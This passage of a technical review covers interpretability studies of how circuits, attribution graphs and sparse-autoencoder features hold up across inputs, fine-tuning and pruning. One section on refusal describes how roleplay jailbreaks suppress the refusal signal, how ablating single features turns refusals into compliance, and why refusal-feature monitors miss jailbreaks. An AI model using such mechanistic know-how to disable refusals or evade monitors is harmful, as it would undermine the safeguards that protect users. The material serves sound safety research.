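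Some circuits have low faithfulness even on the task variant used to find them, without any search for worst-case inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for circuits found with edge attribution patching and limited to 5% of the model. Of 59 circuits tested on the variant that produced them, 17 scored below 0.3, including four that scored zero or less. According to the paper, testing such circuits on another variant would show nothing about the model's mechanism.

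A complete explanation should also reproduce the model's mistakes. If a model is right 95% of the time, a circuit that copies all its correct answers and none of its errors still agrees with it on 95% of prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore measures agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

### Searching again for each kind of input

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) searches for a new circuit on each kind of input and compares the results, rather than testing one circuit on many inputs. Selecting edges with a cutoff produces noisy lists, so Sun keeps a score for every edge, the average change in performance from ablating it. Sun calls the full set of scores a soft circuit. To compare two soft circuits, Sun ranks the edges in each by score and computes Spearman's rank correlation, which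 is 1 when the order is the same. A model has circuit stability on a task if the average correlation between subtasks stays above a chosen threshold for every division of the task considered.

The main test was addition in Gemma-2-2B with numbers of one to eight digits, split into 64 subtasks, one for each combination of lengths. With a threshold of 0.6, the soft circuits fell into about five families, and problems with the longer number first were in a different family from problems with the longer number second. Since $a + b$ equals $b + a$, a model that had learned addition properly should handle both orders the same way. Swapping the two lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%.

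The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and near 1 every subtask is its own family, so "five circuits for addition" would be an overstatement. The families would also be easier to interpret if reported with the correlation between repeated searches on a single subtask. Still, the drop in accuracy is independent evidence that Gemma handles the two orders differently, so the explanations probably changed because the model's computation did.

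Circuits should sometimes change when the input does, as Sun shows with phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. Adding parentheses to a logical expression made only of "not", "True" and "False" never changes its value. The model's soft circuits changed anyway, and its accuracy fell by 40%. Once an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the value, so a model that respects them should compute differently. Phi-1.5 did use different soft circuits in that case, and its accuracy held steady.

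In a final experiment, Sun randomly split a set of sports questions into five parts, so any difference between the parts' soft circuits was noise. In two larger models, the soft circuits agreed more across the parts when the prompt led the model to reason step by step before answering. The noise floor can therefore depend on the prompt, so a before-and-after study would need to prompt the model the same way both times.

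### Attribution graphs when one word is added

An attribution graph shows which transcoder features were active on a single prompt and how much each influenced the others and the output. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one polite, irrelevant ("banana") or insulting word to the end of a question and compared the graphs. They did this for three small models. They called the quarter of features whose activation varied least across the added words "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant".

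On a set of school science questions, the added words raised the average activation of variant features by 108–163% and lowered that of core features by 32–42%. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words may draw computation away from the features that support stable reasoning.

This reading is doubtful for several reasons. A feature for "please" is inactive when nothing is added to the question and active when "please" is added, so it counts as variant by definition. The most active features did match the added words. Influence on the output is a better measure, because it wasn't used to sort the features. It rose by 17–70% for variant features on the science questions, but fell in some conditions on a broader set of exam questions. The percentages also start from a low base. The increases in activation were only 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations, and the decreases in core features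 were smaller and significant only for the stronger insults.

The model's behaviour changed as well. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 24.4% to about 16% whether the appended word was irrelevant or highly insulting, so an unchanged graph would not have reflected this drop. However, the models had to answer with a single token, which an appended word can easily disrupt. When they could answer freely, the effects on accuracy were smaller and mostly not significant.

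Rewording a prompt seems to affect the periphery of attribution graphs more than the core. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares five phrasings of the same question and reports that individual features kept very similar activation patterns, with a stability above 0.90. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs that explain a probe's reading instead of the next word. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs differed at the periphery but shared a core of features that predicted the probe's output. The few features that recur across phrasings therefore deserve more trust than the rest of any single graph.

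### When an attack changes the behaviour: refusal

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Here the attacker wants the behaviour to change, so a good explanation of refusal should change with it. Until recently, the usual explanation was that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported this in 2024, along with the finding that removing the direction disables refusal.

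Later work separates refusing a request from recognising it as harmful. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow it. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction can make the model treat it as harmful, while the refusal direction tends to trigger a refusal directly. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and finds the same structure in five model families. A jailbreak could therefore suppress refusal while the model still recognises the request as harmful.

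To see whether this happens, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. They took the difference between the average activations of the two groups, first for the plain requests ($r$) and then for the same requests inside a jailbreak ($\delta$), and computed how much of the original difference remained:

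$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means it is gone. In the late layers of three models, when the jailbreak succeeded, $\rho$ was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 where the answer begins. When the model still refused, $\rho$ there was 0.26–0.30. So most of the signal was lost there even when the attack failed, and a fairly small remainder separated refusal from compliance. For Llama and Qwen, the jailbreak condition also lacked a standard system message, which might have affected the result, but Gemma had no such message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

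Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing difference back where the answer begins. With the best settings, the model refused every time, though they tested it on the same requests used to calculate the difference. A related edit, based on one part of the jailbreak, also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Activity where the answer begins clearly influences refusal, but an edit that makes a model refuse so many harmless requests has not restored its ability to tell them from harmful ones.

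Individual features respond less consistently to jailbreaks. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) looks for transcoder features that refusal depends on by setting one feature at a time to zero and checking whether the model complies. Zeroing the most influential feature turned 82.5% of the tested refusals into compliance. The paper then compares refused requests with successful jailbreaks that asked for the same thing. Of the 30 features it lists for three chat models, 20 became less active under the jailbreak, one of them by 80%, and 10 became more active. The most influential feature was among those 10, and its activity rose by 16%.

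These results limit what it means to say that a feature causes refusal. Ablation shows that refusal depends on the feature for the requests tested. If a jailbreak suppresses the feature and the refusal disappears, the causal claim holds up, because removing the feature should remove the refusal. But the ten features that became more active did so while the model complied, so their activity is not enough to produce a refusal. Swain and Dutta also found that restoring one suppressed feature rarely brought refusal back, which suggests that many features contribute to refusal. A feature can therefore be necessary for refusing ordinary harmful requests without being the one that an attack disables.

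A safety monitor that tracks refusal features also has difficulty distinguishing a jailbreak from a harmless conversation, because these features are mostly inactive on harmless requests and can be inactive during a jailbreak too. A monitor that measures harmfulness at the request would do better if the signal persists there, as Chowdhury and colleagues found. However, their figures of 0.75–0.80 compare averages over groups of requests, while a monitor has to judge each request individually.

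## Explanations followed through training and fine-tuning

Training changes a model's weights in thousands of small steps, and developers often save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers can search for a new explanation at each checkpoint to see whether the explanation changes, or they can test an early checkpoint's explanation unchanged on a later one to see whether it still works. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from comparing results across these two methods.

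### Heads that change jobs during pretraining

In the main study of circuits during pretraining, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. These models are small by current standards. The study used four simple tasks: the John-and-Mary task, greater-than, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and matching a verb to its subject.

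In Pythia-160m, one attention head began copying the correct name into the answer after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which found the next item in a series (such as 12 after 11), lost this ability near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished models solve the John-and-Mary task. Much as in the published explanation of GPT-2's circuit, heads that detect the repeated name pass this on to heads that steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the other name or lowers the probability of the repeated one. For each of these steps they computed a score:

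$$\text{step score} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step}}{\text{effect of ablating every head that could affect the same target}}$$

The effect is the change in the logit gap between the two names. The target is the next group of heads or, for the last step, the output. At each checkpoint, the researchers selected the heads again, keeping those that passed a test for the role and lowered performance when ablated. One head could therefore replace another without lowering the score. "The same algorithm" here means that heads with the same roles still account for most of the effect at each step, even if the individual heads have changed.

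In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. None changed dramatically once the circuit formed. But at a score of 50%, heads without an assigned role account for half of the effect, so a second mechanism could develop alongside the known one. The test also covers only the algorithm found at the end of training, so it could not identify a different one.

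Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm only on this task. They compared lists of components for all four tasks, and these lists fluctuated more than the algorithm did, especially in the two smallest models. The list for the pronoun task changed considerably even late in training. Their searches for that task and the John-and-Mary task used only 70 examples each, so noise may account for some of the fluctuation.

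### An old circuit in a fine-tuned model

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, also an older study, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether a circuit found in Llama-7B could be reused in three models fine-tuned from it. The models had to read which object was in each of seven boxes and then name the object in one of them. In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task. They ablated all the other heads by setting them to their average activations, then did the same in the fine-tuned models, keeping the same 72 heads.

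| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of old circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (original) | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. Random circuits with the same number of heads had an accuracy of at most 1%, so the old circuit carried over far better than chance. It even worked better in the arithmetic models than in Llama-7B, but it accounts for only 6 or 7 of the 16 percentage points of accuracy that these models gained.

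When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The original heads still perform most of the computation, but the Jaccard index between the old and new circuits can't be higher than 72/175, or 0.41. Someone who saw only this number might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had replaced most of the mechanism.

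The heads also kept their roles. Some find the position of the right object in the text, some pass that position on, and others use it to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues then copied activations from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B while both processed the same text. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This could work only if the two models represent the object in nearly the same way, which is good evidence that fine-tuning improved the mechanism rather than replacing it.

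The circuit contains only attention heads, and the test left every MLP as it was after fine-tuning. A faithfulness of 0.89 therefore shows that the same heads are nearly sufficient when all the MLPs are intact, but not that the MLPs still do what they did before fine-tuning.

### Learning a skill the model lacked

Llama-7B could already do the box task fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose arithmetic tasks that Pythia-1.4B did badly. LoRA fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 46.9% to as much as 97.4% on sums with numbers up to 100, and from 15.7% to 92.7% on number sequences. The researchers searched for a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints, each time keeping the highest-scoring 5% of edges.

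Faithfulness was above 80% for most tasks and above 70% for all, both before and during fine-tuning. But these figures are for a new circuit at each checkpoint, so they show that the search worked on every version of the model, not that the original circuit survived.

Wang and colleagues measured structural change as the average number of nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, divided by the number in the initial circuit. By this measure, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, and they became less frequent as accuracy levelled off.

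The size of the circuits probably explains part of this difference. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or about 400 nodes including the MLPs. It has over 200,000 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately, as they usually are. A circuit with 5% of the edges therefore has more than 10,000 edges, or over 25 per node. Almost any set of that many edges will connect to most of the nodes, so the list of nodes can't change much, and its stability is weak evidence that individual heads kept the same functions.

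Some of the edge changes are noise from edges close to the cutoff. Wang and colleagues altered 10% to 90% of the dataset and compared the resulting circuits, which nearly measures the noise floor. They used the results to show that circuits are more stable in trained models than in a randomly initialised one. The same results could also help estimate how much of the change between checkpoints exceeds the noise.

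Another of their experiments suggests that the edge changes are not all noise. They gave more trainable parameters to the five layers where edges had changed most and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on sums up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. On number sequences it was 92.2% compared with 81.7%, but on multiplication and division the gap was only half a percentage point. Edge changes therefore help identify the layers where the model learns. They are weaker evidence about any particular edge, because noise can average out across the thousands of edges in a layer.

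Wang and colleagues' result may well be compatible with Prakash and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mostly adds components, although Wang and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Prakash and colleagues counted heads and reused an old circuit, while Wang and colleagues counted edges and searched for the circuit again. Running the original Pythia circuit inside the fine-tuned model would help show whether the new edges replaced that circuit or were added to it. For number sequences, the fine-tuned model may have had little to reuse, because the original model was usually wrong.

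### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained base model to follow requests. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), Pandere, Ranka and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of models from three families, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They gave each model a false statement, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and measured how often its answers followed the statement instead of what it had learned in training.

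The instruction-tuned models followed a single-sentence false claim much less often than the base models did. The rate fell from 68% to 26% for Llama, from 65% to 22% for Qwen, and from 87% to 37% for Gemma. (Both versions nearly always followed a longer passage with made-up supporting details.) Yet eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after tuning. Edges overlapped less, with Jaccard indices from 0.39 to 0.61.

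Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning adjusts how strongly the model uses existing heads. Their ablations support this. Suppressing five heads that favour the prompt made base models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while suppressing random late-layer heads had almost no effect. Tuned models showed smaller effects in the same direction because they seldom followed the prompt even without suppression.

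The evidence about edges is harder to interpret, because an index of 0.39 means little without a noise floor. For heads, Pandere and colleagues compare the overlap with what random selection would give, a baseline that is easy to exceed. They also expect tools calibrated on a base model to transfer directly to its tuned version, but a probe could fail if the same heads wrote their output in a different direction.

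*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull an estimate towards it, in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The anchoring circuits of the base and instruction-tuned versions had an edge overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.64 to 0.66. Within a single model, the overlap between the circuits for low and high anchors was 0.66 to 0.71. Tuning therefore changed the circuit only slightly more than switching from a low anchor to a high one did.

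*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that only 12–29% of the neurons selected for naming capitals and matching verbs to subjects were the same before and after tuning, although they were concentrated in much the same layers. Tuning may not account for all of this turnover, because Li and Subramani found that important neurons differ greatly between examples even in an unchanged model.

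*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) finds that, in five pairs of models, instruction tuning hardly changed how similar the circuits for verb agreement are across languages. The circuits themselves may still have changed, because their similarity could stay the same if they all changed together.

Most of these tasks may be poor tests of the effects of instruction tuning. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their activations were similar at corresponding depths on web text, but differed in the later layers on instructions. Completing a short factual sentence is closer to web text than to an instruction, so a circuit for it could survive even if tuning had changed much of how the model handles requests.

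### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards good answers that the model produces itself. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared how the two methods affect circuits for science questions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The circuit found after supervised fine-tuning contained 52% of the original circuit's attention heads, compared with 68% after RL. They suggest that this difference may help explain why RL causes less forgetting of earlier skills.

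These circuits are so large that much of the overlap would occur by chance. The original circuit contains 51.6% of the model's attention heads. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning contains 46.0%, so a random set of that many heads would include about 46% of the original circuit. The expected figure for the circuit after RL is 51%. The actual overlaps are 6 and 17 percentage points higher, respectively.

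Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started RL from the fine-tuned model, not the original. If the figures are right, fine-tuning disrupted the circuit, and RL then moved it back towards its earlier form rather than preserving it. Repeating the search on the original model would show whether the gap between 52% and 68% is larger than the noise. These results all come from one model with 3 billion parameters.

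Other comparisons use summary statistics of the edge scores instead of lists of heads. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) finds that both intensity and diversity increase after RL fine-tuning. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces the rise in intensity for four training methods in three domains. However, one of its activation measures gave different results for two equally healthy models, and the paper concludes that such a measure cannot by itself show what RL changed.

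*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) makes the boldest claim that circuits stay in place when models are trained to reason at length. It uses "circuit" in a much coarser sense than usual, to mean a block of neighbouring layers that improves reasoning if the model runs through it twice. Panuganti predicts where these blocks are from activation statistics. The paper reports that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate that reasoning model, have their blocks in the same positions as the models they started from.

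Panuganti's figures only partly support this. For Qwen, the predicted blocks are layers 6–10 and 24–26 in the original model, and layers 6–8 and 25–27 in the distilled one. The paper lists no original model to compare with the distilled Llama model. Panuganti tested predictions by duplicating layers in several other models, but not in the distilled ones. The distilled Llama model and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model also have the same predicted blocks, although different companies trained them. The positions may mostly reflect the depth and design of the network, which fine-tuning doesn't change, so they are weak evidence that a reasoning mechanism survived.

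*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces what leads a reasoning model to write "Wait" and reconsider, and finds that the model relies partly on representations already present in the base model. The paper also sorts MLP neurons into categories, such as those related to reasoning, and infers from similar proportions in the base and reasoning models that reasoning training has a relatively small effect on the overall computation. But the proportions could stay the same while individual neurons moved between categories, so the traced example is stronger evidence that the reasoning model reuses the base model's representations.

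### Input attributions during retraining

Input attributions are easier to track, because the words of a sentence or the columns of a table keep their meaning when the model changes. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fine-tuned two small text classifiers for five epochs (passes through the training data). After each epoch, he scored every token in the same 500 texts and compared the order of the scores with the previous epoch's. The drift at epoch $t$ is

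$$D_t = 1 - \text{average rank correlation between epochs } t-1 \text{ and } t$$

The stabilization point is the earliest epoch at which the average of $D_t$ and $D_{t+1}$ is no higher than the run's median drift. It was epoch 3 for both classifiers on both datasets, with all three random seeds. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that explanations settle early in training.

The definition makes this result nearly inevitable. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If drift falls steadily, the median is $(D_3 + D_4)/2$. The average at epoch 3 equals this median, and the average at epoch 2 is higher. Every steadily falling curve therefore counts as stabilizing at epoch 3, whether drift drops almost to zero or barely changes. Longer runs and a threshold fixed in advance would make the measure more informative.

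In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a token that gave away the correct label to 80% of the training texts. The share of the attribution on this token peaked near epoch 3, at about the time when the attributions counted as stable under the measure. Accuracy on clean texts stayed fairly high, though its peak was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than without the shortcut. Checking which tokens received the attribution was more useful than measuring how much it changed.

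*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) examines whether an old model's explanations still apply to its replacement. The models were isolation forests, which flag a card transaction as suspicious if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. Ozechi trained one model on the earliest 60% of the transactions, divided the rest into four periods, and trained a new model for each period on all the data up to that point.

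Ozechi tested each explanation by replacing its five highest-ranked features with typical values and measuring how much the new model's score changed. Replacing the top features from the old model's explanations changed the score 72–77% as much as replacing those from the new model's own explanations, and about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing random features. The gap between the old and new models' explanations did not widen over the four periods.

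Ozechi sensibly concludes that explanations should be regenerated after every update, but the update may not have caused the whole gap. Isolation forests split data at random, so a second model trained on the same data would also give somewhat different explanations. If this randomness alone reduced the effect by a quarter, it would explain why the gap appears at once and never grows. Training a second model on the original data would settle this. The result also comes from a single dataset and tree-based models, so it is at most an analogy for neural networks.

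### When to expect an old circuit to work

The entity-tracking results fit the idea that a circuit survives mild fine-tuning. The old circuit's faithfulness was 0.97 where accuracy barely changed, and 0.88 or 0.89 where accuracy rose by 16 points. With three fine-tuned models, this is only suggestive. LoRA can't explain the high faithfulness, because training on the same arithmetic data without it gave almost the same result.

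However, the heads can stay mostly the same even when behaviour changes a lot. In Pandere and colleagues' experiments, the models became much more sceptical of false claims while using mostly the same heads. Whether the base model already has the ability may matter more. Tuning that makes a model use an existing ability more or less could leave the circuit in place, while tuning that teaches a new ability would have to build a circuit or reroute an existing one. The results on Wang and colleagues' arithmetic tasks seem consistent with this, but it remains a guess until someone tests old circuits on tasks that range from familiar to new.

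The circuit studies cover models of up to about 8 billion parameters and mostly tasks with a fixed template and a very short answer, so they leave most of what people want from current models untested. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, in which case further training could move a model from one algorithm to another. The evidence on size is mixed. Larger Pythia models had steadier circuits during pretraining, but in Wang and colleagues' comparison of three models, the largest (OPT-6.7B) changed most during fine-tuning. Those three models came from different families, so size may not be the reason.

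Developers also update a model many times, whereas these fine-tuning studies follow at most two stages of training. If each update reduced a circuit's faithfulness by a tenth, five updates would leave about 59% of the original. The constant gap in Ozechi's study doesn't rule out such a cumulative loss, because he trained each new model from scratch instead of updating the previous one.

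## Feature dictionaries reused on a changed model

Training a new SAE after every model update takes a lot of compute, so researchers test whether they can keep using the old one. They train an SAE on one version of a model, apply it unchanged to the next version, and compare its scores on the two.

Three kinds of score matter, and an SAE can do well on one and badly on another. The first is reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or by how well the model predicts text with the SAE in place. The second is sparsity, usually given as $L_0$, the average number of features active on a token. If $L_0$ rises from 50 to 200, the SAE may still reconstruct well, but a reader has four times as many features to examine per token. The third is whether single features are still useful, which a sparse probe tests by measuring how well a concept, such as French text, can be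 detected from only the one, two or five most relevant features.

An SAE trained on web pages will probably do worse on chat transcripts even if the model hasn't changed, so a fair test uses the same text for both versions of the model.

### From base model to chat model

In an early study, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, then applied each SAE to the other version of its model. On Mistral's chat version, the base SAE recovered 98.9% of the loss, compared with 99.0% for the chat model's own SAE.

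The base SAE did worse than the chat SAE on the other metrics. It explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69.2%, and needed 126 active features per token instead of 101. Loss recovered barely reflects this gap because removing the activation raises Mistral's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so almost any reasonable reconstruction scores close to 100%.

These results also exclude activations with unusually large values, which the swapped SAEs reconstructed very badly. These activations make up less than 1% of the total and come mostly from the start-of-text marker. On a third model, Gemma v1 2B, the swap failed altogether, and Kissane and colleagues note that the weights of its base and chat versions differ unusually widely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?* also found poor transfer on Gemma-2b and better transfer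 on Mistral-7B. It adds that some individual Gemma features may transfer even though the dictionary as a whole does so poorly.

Kissane and colleagues continued training the base SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, which brought it to about the same quality as a new SAE trained on 800 million. They did not check whether the retuned SAE's features were still as interpretable.

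*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also worked well on the chat version. It speculates that fine-tuning mostly re-weights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter less for predicting the next token.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of changing the text and changing the model separately. They trained SAEs on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching from web text to chat transcripts on the same model raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%. Switching to the chat model then added only 2–3%. Attributing the whole increase to the model would therefore overestimate its effect about threefold.

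Galichin and colleagues then looked at the web-text tokens on which the base and chat activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The sets of active features overlapped with a Jaccard index of only 0.1 to 0.5, yet the old SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active and that new ones aren't needed. The overlap is low partly because they chose the tokens whose activations differed most, so it isn't typical of all text.

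### Pruning

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied Google's public SAEs to pruned Gemma models and compared two ways of choosing which weights to delete. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest products.

The table also lists the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among when it predicts the next one.

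| Model | Weights deleted | FVU of old SAE | Active features per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

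Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their SAEs, at least at moderate levels of pruning. On Gemma 3, the old SAE still reconstructs activations accurately, with an FVU of 0.024, but the pruned model's perplexity is so high that it no longer works as a language model. Gemma 2 is a more useful test of this conclusion because Wanda only doubled its perplexity, though from a starting value that the paper calls anomalously high. The SAE's FVU on Gemma 2 rose by 0.106.

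A few very large coordinates may explain why reconstruction can look so good in a broken model. FVU adds up squared errors, so an SAE that reconstructs the largest coordinates accurately scores well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. When Borobia and colleagues rescaled all coordinates to the same variance and trained their own SAEs on Gemma 3, the FVU was 0.367 even before pruning, with 64 active features. These SAEs were smaller and had less training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

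They also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and counted a feature as surviving if its direction in the old SAE nearly matched one in the new SAE. Rare features survived much more often than common ones. After magnitude pruning of 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. The old and new SAEs apparently started from the same random seed, since SAEs with different seeds matched on only 1–4% of their features. A rare feature gets few updates during training and may stay near its starting direction in both SAEs, so its survival could be weak evidence about the model.

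Surviving features seemed to matter no more to the output than the others. Switching off one feature at a time changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount for both groups, differing by at most 1.2%. However, each test also replaced the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and the reconstruction error probably caused most of the change. If so, the test would give similar results for any two groups of features.

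### Fine-tuning on four tasks

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, one each for logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. He then compared each copy's activations with the original model's on the same held-out examples, first directly and then through a frozen SAE with about 262,000 features.

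| Task | Training examples | Activations, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

All the figures are cosine similarities. The paper's introduction gives the lowest as 0.509 rather than 0.557. Most of the fall came early. On mathematics, the similarity of the layer 22 features had already dropped to 0.793 after 400 examples.

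Chopra treats the contrast between the two measures as a sign that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the representation that the raw activations conceal. There is a simpler possibility. Activations in a language model often have a large component in common, whatever the text. Suppose that this component accounts for 90% of the squared length of every activation. Two unrelated texts would then have a cosine similarity of 0.90, and a similarity of 0.96 would leave

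$$\frac{0.96 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0.60$$

for the part that varies from text to text. That is close to the 0.557 that Chopra found for the SAE features. The 90% is only an illustration, but subtracting the average activation before comparing would show how much of the contrast is real. Moving the original activations by the same distance in random directions would provide a noise floor for the features.

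### Fine-tuning CLIP, with and without a brake

The old dictionary did worst in the image-and-text model CLIP. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on CLIP's image representations and fine-tuned the model to classify ImageNet photographs.

| Training method | FVU of old SAE | Original features still active | Similarity to original (CKA) | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted images |
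|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Averaging old and new weights | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on any movement | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-based penalty | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The shifted images come from four test sets that include sketches and unusually difficult photographs. CKA measures whether images that are similar in one model's representation are also similar in another's. It ignores rotations, so the fall to 0.40 shows that ordinary fine-tuning did more than rotate the representation. An FVU of 1.28 means the old SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately than always predicting their average would.

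Penalizing changes in each image's representation prevented nearly all of this. The penalty is a multiple of $\lVert \Delta r\rVert^2$, where $\Delta r = r^{\text{ft}} - r^0$ and $r^0$ and $r^{\text{ft}}$ are the representations before and after fine-tuning. It kept the FVU at 0.23 and gave higher accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted images than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The SAE-based method has two terms. With $s^0$ and $s^{\text{ft}}$ for an image's SAE features before and after, $\Delta s = s^{\text{ft}} - s^0$, and $p$ for the size of the dictionary, it adds

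$$\lambda_{\text{resid}}\,\lVert \Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k:\,s^0_k = 0} \lvert s^{\text{ft}}_k\rvert$$

to the training loss. The second term discourages features that were inactive on the image before fine-tuning, but lets the model strengthen or weaken those that were already active. The first is easier to understand after rearranging it. The SAE's error on the original representation is $r^0 - W_{\text{dec}}s^0$, and on the new one it is $r^{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{dec}}s^{\text{ft}}$. The difference between them is exactly $\Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}\Delta s$, so the first term keeps the SAE's error where it was.

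As expected from this training, the old SAE still fits the model, and more of its features stay active. Testing the model with a second SAE, trained on the original CLIP from another seed, would show whether the stability extends beyond the dictionary used in training. Morelli and colleagues describe the accuracy gain over the simple penalty as marginal. The SAE-based version did better on photographs from wildlife cameras, where the original CLIP is weak and has more to learn. It scored 38.1 on cameras in new locations, compared with 34.7.

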